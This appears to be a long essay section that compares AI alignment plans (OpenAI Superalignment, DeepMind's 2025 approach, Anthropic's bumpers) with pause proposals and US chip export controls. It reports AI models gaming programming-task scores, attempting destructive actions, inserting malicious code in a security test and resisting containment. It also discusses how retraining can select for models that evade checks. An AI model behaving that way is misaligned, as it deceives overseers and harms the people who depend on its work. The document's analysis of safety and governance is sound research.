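Anthropic's promise in September 2023 to pause until its safeguards caught up with its models relied on somebody inventing those safeguards. OpenAI had announced the best-known attempt to do so two months earlier. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave a new team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

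OpenAI wrote that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent system, or to stop one from going rogue. The training methods of the time relied on people to judge a model's behaviour, and people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI also thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade.

OpenAI planned first to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person. It would then use huge amounts of computing power to do far more of this research than people could. The first automated researcher would help to align a more capable system, which would help to align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Before trusting the first one, OpenAI needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge and a way to check the resulting model. It also planned to deliberately train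 some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power (compute) it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. The newsletter *OpenAI's Superalignment team, Musk's xAI launches* described this as the largest single commitment of its kind by any leading laboratory or government.

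In a footnote, OpenAI also said that to succeed, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other experts in machine learning and safety. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped the findings would at least help everyone plan.

### What happened to the promised compute

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Six people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to the promised share, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

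One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the 20% meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the last year. The pledge also covered a fifth of only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's supply later grew fourfold, the pledged share would be a twentieth of the new total.

Five sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's staff revolted and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. A sixth source said the shortage had been there from the start. All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike's public complaint supports their claim that the team was short of chips. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied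 to Leike that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe.

OpenAI never tried Superalignment seriously enough to test whether it was feasible. The team did some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but according to one of the sources it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. Its collapse is therefore good evidence of how willing OpenAI was to commit resources to alignment research, but very little evidence of whether the plan would have worked. The same is true of the pause that the 2023 letter asked for, which nobody tried either.

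### The same questions, put to Superalignment

Critics of a pause asked that year whether anyone could verify it, whether it would survive competition, and what would happen if it only partly worked. OpenAI's Superalignment plan does badly on the same questions.

No outsider could verify the pledge, and even the team could not say what keeping it would have involved. David Manheim had objected that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, but a pause at least has an obvious meaning, since a company is either doing a large training run or not. At quarterly budget meetings, the team had to compete for chips that OpenAI also needed for its products. Anyone who had applied Nora Belrose's rule and asked what OpenAI would actually do under commercial pressure might well have predicted a smaller programme than the one it announced.

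Both proposals had low readiness. A pause needed thresholds and inspectors, while superalignment needed an automated researcher, a method for training it on work that people cannot judge, and a way to tell whether the training had worked. Inspectors have monitored other dangerous technologies, but nobody has aligned a system much smarter than people. However, machine learning researchers had recently solved many problems that looked hard, and diplomats had no comparable record of success.

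Partial success could also have added risk. A subtly unreliable automated researcher might produce alignment work that looked right but was wrong. Even a reliable one would be dangerous, because an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do research on making AI more capable. Completing the first stage of the plan would therefore speed up both kinds of research, and the result would depend on how the company divided its compute between them. OpenAI had publicly promised a particular division but, according to Kahn, did not keep to it.

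The Superalignment plan had named leaders, a deadline, a budget and a definition of success. The pause letter had a shorter deadline and no budget. OpenAI could also begin without permission from a rival or a government, so somebody was much more likely to attempt Superalignment than the pause. These advantages made Superalignment more feasible to start, but an even-handed judge in 2023 would have had to call the completion of either proposal speculative.

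### Google DeepMind's approach of 2025

Later plans had more modest aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) set out how Google DeepMind hoped to avoid harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. The plan covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), in particular a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves any new dangers from superintelligence for later work.

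DeepMind treats misuse and misalignment separately. To prevent misuse, it tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If so, it restricts access to the model, protects it from theft, and has its own people try to break these protections. Against misalignment, the first step is to get good judgements of a model's behaviour, with help from AI systems, and to train the model on them. The next is to look for situations where that training might fail. DeepMind then assumes that some faults will remain and limits what the model can do, much as a company guards against an employee it does not fully trust. Finally, it tests whether these measures are enough.

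The plan depends on several assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will reach AGI by continuing to improve roughly the methods they use now.
- Nothing fundamental stops AI systems from exceeding human ability, so human judgement alone will not be enough.
- Powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so the safeguards have to be ones that developers can add quickly to the way they already train models.
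- AI may automate much of the research and speed it up, leaving little calendar time to react.
- Abilities will not leap ahead suddenly as long as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually.

The plan relies most heavily on the last of these, because it lets developers find mistakes in one generation of models and correct them before the next. Shah and colleagues write that if developers went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would very likely miss some major problem. The assumption allows for rapid progress in calendar time, provided the inputs grow gradually. It could fail if a long pause ended abruptly, which is the overhang objection again, or if someone made a sudden discovery during an uninterrupted race.

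The authors pass over some theoretical methods in their own field that might offer stronger guarantees, because it is unclear whether anyone could finish them in time. They prefer methods that are "ready sooner, but with rough edges". People who consider a treaty too slow use the same reasoning, which here also counts against some kinds of alignment research.

To show that a system is safe, DeepMind would write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The easiest case to make is that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but might soon stop applying. A developer would then need to show that the developer would notice and stop harmful behaviour, that training had given the system the right goals, or that researchers understood the system well enough to certify it. They considered the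 field far from that level of understanding.

They call the approach a research agenda, "a roadmap rather than a solution", and describe governance as "equally if not more important". If one developer adds protections against misuse and another does not, a criminal can use the less secure system. If a careless developer races ahead, restraint by the others may achieve little. The plan therefore needs rivals to cooperate, as a pause does, but it leaves that half of the problem outside its scope. That is reasonable in a technical paper, but it is a mistake to compare only the technical half of this plan with a pause that has to include its own politics.

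### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for a world in which there is no time to understand alignment properly. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The idea is to notice when a model has turned out misaligned and try again, without needing a theory that predicts which attempts will succeed. It works roughly as follows:

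1. Train a model and then use existing methods to make it helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Examine it at several points with many different methods, looking for signs of misalignment.
3. If a sign appears, look for the likely cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
5. Continue until the model shows no more signs. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change the plan and explain why alignment seems out of reach.
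6. Start using the model inside and outside the company, keep monitoring it, and return to the third step if new signs appear.

Anthropic assumes here that ordinary training might produce a misaligned system, but that existing methods can produce a well-aligned one, at least under good conditions. It also assumes that some known technique would reveal dangerous misalignment before it did irreversible harm, and that researchers will not soon have a theory good enough to make this checking unnecessary.

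Its evidence for the third assumption was that several such techniques had succeeded in a trial, and that there had been almost no cases of naturally arising misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. The record of misalignment is encouraging but incomplete, because it would leave out faults that nobody has caught and that have not yet done harm. In one case, Anthropic found partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model gaming the scoring of programming tasks. Changes to the training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

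Anthropic hopes that half a dozen checks will be enough because they fail in different ways, though it does not expect any single one to be reliable. Suppose each of six checks misses 40% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, only 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, of misaligned models will get past all six. That percentage could be far higher if the checks all share a blind spot.

Even a low figure does not settle how far to trust a model that passes. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes every check. If aligned models always pass, then

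P(misaligned | passes) = (1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + a].

If *m* is 1%, someone who thinks half of all attempts succeed should put the chance that a passing model is misaligned at about 1%, while someone who thinks only one in twenty succeeds should put it at about 16%. The numbers are invented, but a difference like this in starting beliefs can lead two people to accept the same test results and disagree about releasing the model. Anthropic also argues that the danger depends on how likely a person thought misalignment was beforehand.

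Another problem is that each time developers retrain a model to pass the checks, they may be selecting for models that merely evade them. Anthropic thought it plausible that with a full set of excellent checks it could repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three of them, even a handful of rounds might be too many.

Anthropic sets two limits on the plan. First, it covers early systems at about the level of a human expert, and its main assumptions would probably start to fail for systems that reason far better than people. Anthropic hoped that by then trustworthy automated researchers could take over much of the safety work, which was also OpenAI's idea in 2023. Second, if aligning even an early system turns out to be very slow and expensive, the plan depends on competitors and regulators giving developers as much time as they need. That would be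 very like a pause, and Anthropic did not explain how to get one. It had chosen the approach partly because competition and weak regulation meant it could not count on being able to wait for a deeper understanding.

### Why a gap in research looks different from a gap in politics

Each of these plans has a large gap. Readers tend to treat such gaps as work to be done, but they often treat a gap in a treaty as a reason to give up. One commenter in an online discussion of AI safety suggested that this is because a pause involves real people and existing governments, whose failings are well known, while alignment work concerns a technology that does not exist yet. In this view, researchers who notice a flaw in their best idea for making the technology safe can add it to a list of problems to fix before anyone builds the system, which feels like progress. Someone working on a pause cannot add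 "fix democracy" to such a list, because they have to work with the government they have.

Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits some of the record. Evan Hubinger treated the missing tests this way in his 2023 defence of company scaling policies. Shah and colleagues likewise end their summary by mentioning the "many open problems yet to be solved" and invite others to help.

The difference is partly fair, because a researcher who finds a flaw can start working on it immediately, while a citizen who notices that parliaments are slow can't do much about it. But people can work on some of a pause's problems, such as how to detect a large training run or where to set a threshold, without first reforming democratic institutions. Alignment plans also depend on existing institutions with well-known faults, as the Superalignment team depended on OpenAI and its executives for chips.

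The list of open problems also depends on the condition "before anyone builds the system". A flaw on the list is harmless only if developers will wait until it is fixed. If they won't, the flaw counts against the strategy as much as a hostile legislature counts against a treaty. Treating unsolved research problems as mere tasks therefore assumes that somebody can stop when necessary, which critics of a pause doubt.

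### What alignment research can point to

There are still good reasons to be more patient with research. It can begin without the consent of anyone outside the laboratory, it produces useful results long before it is finished, and some of its progress is measurable. An unsigned treaty offers much less evidence of progress.

Alignment research's advantage on consent is greatest at the start, because researchers can study today's models without permission from a rival or a foreign government. They may need expensive chips, though, which whoever controls the budget must approve. Rivals would still have to use the results for every powerful system to be safe.

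Partial results in alignment have been valuable. Training on human feedback, an early alignment method, also helped make chatbots useful. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, cites it in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as an example of how closely progress in alignment and in general ability have gone together. He sees this as a reason to do the two together, but it also means that partial success in alignment may bring forward the more capable systems it was meant to prepare for. Alignment research can also inform a decision about a pause. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that it could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

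Measurements show that models usually behave better than they did. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos model, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, for destructive actions. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version attempted destructive actions in only 0.3% of cases in one test, and it was less destructive than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in a separate study of programming work. Progress since then has been uneven. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated alignment test but slightly worse than Opus 5, another recent model. Mythos 5.1 was too ready to believe people who claimed authorisation without proof. Pachocki calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure.

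A low failure rate is reassuring only if the remaining failures are mild. At 0.3%, a million comparable cases would produce 3,000 destructive attempts, and more capable models with more freedom to act could do more damage with each attempt. Similarly, according to the analysis of the Mythos system card, average behaviour can improve while the rare failures become much more serious.

Anthropic's own ratings moved in that direction during 2026, even as measured behaviour improved in several respects. In April it judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would need to reduce risks faster to keep them low. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty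 after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In one UK AI Security Institute test that July, a Claude model put malicious code into a real software project.

Outside graders have been harsher. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has a panel of AI academics and governance experts grade the companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in the institute's December 2025 index, every company got a D or an F for existential safety, the category that covers plans for managing superintelligence. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the panel failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments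 to pause at set danger thresholds. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, so its grades are not neutral, and they measure company policy as well as technical progress. But they match what several of the companies' own researchers were saying by autumn.

### Readiness in late 2026

In September 2026, less than a year before OpenAI's deadline, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's 2023 footnote required a solution to convince the experts. By that standard the problem was unsolved, and Pachocki was among the experts who were not convinced.

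OpenAI was still following much the same plan. Pachocki's first priority was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. But OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, was becoming less reliable, and he thought a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations was unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. He said the monitoring problem might be solvable and described research on it. He also wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety requirements that companies must meet before they continue, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI published an account that same weekend of how AI was speeding up its research.

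A few days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quotes his personal estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk.

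These two judgements are compatible. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, and Hubinger presumably expects most of it to come from later, more capable systems. Together, the judgements mean that evidence about today's models, however good, covers only part of what an alignment plan has to achieve. Paul Christiano, who in 2023 had expected company policies to bring most of the benefit of a pause, had also grown more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit to reduce that risk.

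By November the doubts extended to existing models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

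The article's sources were anonymous and it says only "many", so it does not establish what share of the staff agree. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources are close to systems that outsiders cannot examine, and their account is consistent with what Pachocki and Hubinger had written under their own names. Anthropic had also set a precedent for holding a model back when it said in August that it did not plan to release an internal system called Model 2. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic rated Model 2 only slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The models that Mills's sources described in November, by contrast, were far more powerful than anything on sale.

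An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. Some employees favoured keeping the most advanced systems for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Both companies' plans rely on giving such systems important research work internally, where a misaligned one could do serious damage before any customer saw it.

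## US controls on AI chips as a test of compute governance

Outsiders can rarely check what a company does with an AI model inside its own buildings. Compute governance relies on tracking chips, which is easier. It has also been tried in practice for several years, unlike an AI treaty or a method for aligning superintelligence. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most capable AI chips out of China, mainly to protect a military and economic lead. A government that wanted to limit AI development for safety would also have to count chips, learn who uses them and find any that are diverted.

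### Why chips are a point of control

Unlike software, which anyone can copy across a border in seconds, AI chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these processors need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, and announced the study with the question "Is a pause enforceable?".

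Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government could find more. Large sites are conspicuous because 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's widely used H100 draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

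### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls in October 2022. They restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China that stayed under the communication limit. BIS (2023) tightened the controls a year later, which ended sales of the H800 to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply such chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese company could still rent chips that a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned.

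In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced licensing for chips worldwide and controls on the weights of some advanced AI models. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). In May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

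Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration required licences for the H20, another weakened Nvidia chip, and in July it agreed to grant them. In September BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule on affiliates until November 2026.

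The next change gave Chinese buyers a chance of getting much better chips. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for the Nvidia H200 with a case-by-case review. Exports of a product to China could not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen its remote users. BIS still presumed that it would refuse licences to send the same chips to Chinese companies' sites abroad, such as one in Kuala Lumpur.

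The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

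CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it.

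### How many chips got through

Estimates of smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much larger total. Using its own data, it found that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about one kilowatt per H100, including the rest of the server, that would be about 1.5 million chips. Newer chips draw more power, so the real number may be lower, though each one also performs more computation. The think tank's estimate covers only one year, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

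Individual cases suggest that the illegal trade is large. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) reported that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. US officials are also examining Megaspeed, a company that reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but nobody has published how many, so the $12 billion is not an estimate of smuggling.

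BIS has few people to investigate such cases. The Center for a New American Security has pointed out that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore that involved Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The November rule relies heavily on exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers, including who owns them. This extends the government's reach at little public expense, but these companies lose a sale whenever they find a problem.

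### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the evidence of their effect is indirect. Some of it suggests that they have hindered Chinese development. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his main problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Companies would also be unlikely to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they could easily get equally good ones at home. Within about two weeks of the November rule, SemiAnalysis linked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business to it, an indication of how much Chinese demand had moved to rented chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adapt by training models at home and running them overseas.

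Chinese developers nevertheless stayed close behind. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original 2022 controls. Its success therefore reflects a gap in those controls as well as good engineering.

A lead also shrinks when ideas spread. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China, and assumes that the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from advances that spread from the leader. If that is roughly right, chip controls affect only part of what keeps China close. We therefore can't tell from a six-month gap alone whether the controls work quite well or hardly matter.

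### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its location would make smuggling much harder. In the most direct method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = ct / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The weak point is the secret key with which the chip signs its replies. Somebody who extracts the key can have another device answer from the approved location.

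The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Its sponsors said the technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could do the location checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. However, Reuters had reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built optional software that could show which country a chip was running in.

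The Association may have been thinking of checks that work reliably on every exported chip, even when smugglers try to defeat them, while Foster's contacts may have been thinking only of a working feature. The Association's members would also bear the costs if the bill passed, while three companies that wrote to Congress in its favour, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit. The claims that the technology was "infeasible" and "ready" both came from people with money at stake, and public tests against determined attackers would be better evidence than either.

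The bill is less demanding than this dispute suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several kinds, including timed signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The bill also permits a company's own statement of where its chips are, which would add little if the company is the smuggler.

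In early December negotiators were still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip restrictions for that package.

### What it would take to verify a limit on training

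Tools for policing chip exports could also help police an agreement to limit AI, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out. The paper adds that these tools only detect violations, which somebody still has to investigate and act on. An agreement between rivals would need more verification, because inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

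Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: ensuring that known sites obey the limit, that every new chip goes to a known site, and that no large stock of existing chips remains hidden. For each task, they then ask how small a cluster can become before inspection stops working.

For known sites, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that countries declare their chips and move them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features on the chips. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they would switch the chips off. For new chips, officials would track each one from the factory and halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures technically sufficient today, although parts of them still need development.

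Their confidence rests on the two emergency measures. Cutting the power would certainly stop a training run, and closing a few factories would stop the supply of new chips. But these measures would also shut down useful AI services and possibly much of the chip industry. Better monitoring would allow permitted work to continue, so it is important for political feasibility. The study does not examine legal or commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after inspectors caught a violation.

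Finding hidden chips is the hardest of the three problems. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building that size. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide them, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. They caution that the lower figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

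The danger posed by a hidden site depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals they review cap the total arithmetic operations in a training run, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have exceeded the two lower caps. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, a cluster of *N* chips reaches a cap of *C* operations in C / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds. This gives the following times.

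| H100s in the cluster | How easy to find | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Visible from orbit, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable unless hidden | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 9½ months | 8 years | 790 years |

A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly easy to verify, because anyone breaking it would need either a site large enough to notice or many years. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster too small for satellites to spot could exceed the cap within a month. Stricter caps therefore leave a wider margin before AI becomes dangerous but are harder to verify.

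Verification methods are closer to ready for counting sites than for judging the AI systems inside them. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from superintelligence, considers how inspectors could make sure that a developer has not substituted a weaker model during a test. MIRI expects minimal versions of the necessary techniques soon, but warns that current chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. It also notes that AI capabilities are outpacing the ability to test them, the same weakness that made company scaling policies hard to apply. MIRI wants research on secure testing to start before anyone urgently needs it.

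### Fewer chips for the same result

Caps on training computation also become less effective over time, because better methods reduce the number of operations needed. If the computation needed for dangerous AI halved every nine months, the rate Matthew Barnett cited for image recognition, a system that needed 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 after two and a half years and 1,000 after five. The training site would go from one that is difficult to hide to one that resembles a hotel. Better chips shrink the site further, and new methods let developers spread a training run across several sites.

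Regulators could respond by lowering the cap, but then they would have to monitor more sites, and more people could cheat. A pause might itself slow the trend, because researchers need chips to test new methods, and a ban on some kinds of research might slow it further. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such a ban would achieve, and enforcing it would probably be harder than counting chips.

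A cap on training does not count the computing used to run models. Many recent models give better answers when they spend longer reasoning about a question, so a developer can gain ability without a larger training run. Thousands of copies of a model can also run at once. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, would let people keep running existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody created more dangerous systems, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model, including some that might be small.

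The November 2026 US rule avoids part of this problem. It limits how much computing power a Chinese company can rent without a licence at a data centre, whether to train or run models. Its threshold of about 760 H100s is far below what satellites can detect. BIS can set it that low because the data centre's operator already knows who the customers are, though this depends on the operator being honest.

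### Moderate for one purpose and extreme for another

In practice, a verified pause would need the same chip registers, location checks and inspections as compute governance, plus a stricter limit on what chip owners may do. Yet people often present compute governance as the moderate alternative to a pause. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay on governing AI published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, addresses the objection that verification "sinks the pause". It raises the question of why any other restraint would hold if nobody can verify what the most advanced systems can do. The question is fair, because anyone who rejects a pause on the ground that chips will get past the controls has also given a reason to doubt export controls.

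The US has usually responded to leaks in its export controls by tightening them, as BIS did in 2023 and again in 2026. Critics of a pause more often treat possible leaks as a reason not to try one. The policies' different aims justify some of this difference. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, so a leak reduces their benefit without eliminating it. A pause is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level, so a single hidden project could defeat it. But a leaky pause would cause some delay if cheats could gather only small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips may remain unaccounted for worldwide. These chips could pass the cap of 10²⁷ in about a month if they were collected in one place, but they would be much less useful scattered across many buildings.

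This record also bears on proposals for a pause. Holly Elmore argued in 2023 that a moratorium was practical partly because nearly all developers depended on Nvidia, but that dependence did not stop restricted chips from reaching China in large numbers. Fewer chips might be smuggled under a treaty, because China would have agreed to it and would have some interest in catching its own smugglers, whereas it has none in enforcing American export controls. But a government that decided to cheat on the treaty could hide far more than a smuggler can.

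A single government has a large advantage in speed. BIS issued the November rule without the usual prior comment period, and it took effect within days. But deciding to act took much longer, since Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad for four years after the first controls. A sceptic who expects negotiators to need years to agree on inspections should count those four years too. Delay would be more dangerous under a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so a government that breaks it secretly can catch up sooner. If progress were proportional to computing power, doubling the follower's chips would cut the 12 months to six, halving the time inspectors have to notice and the other side has to respond. That is a reason to limit chip production as well as training.

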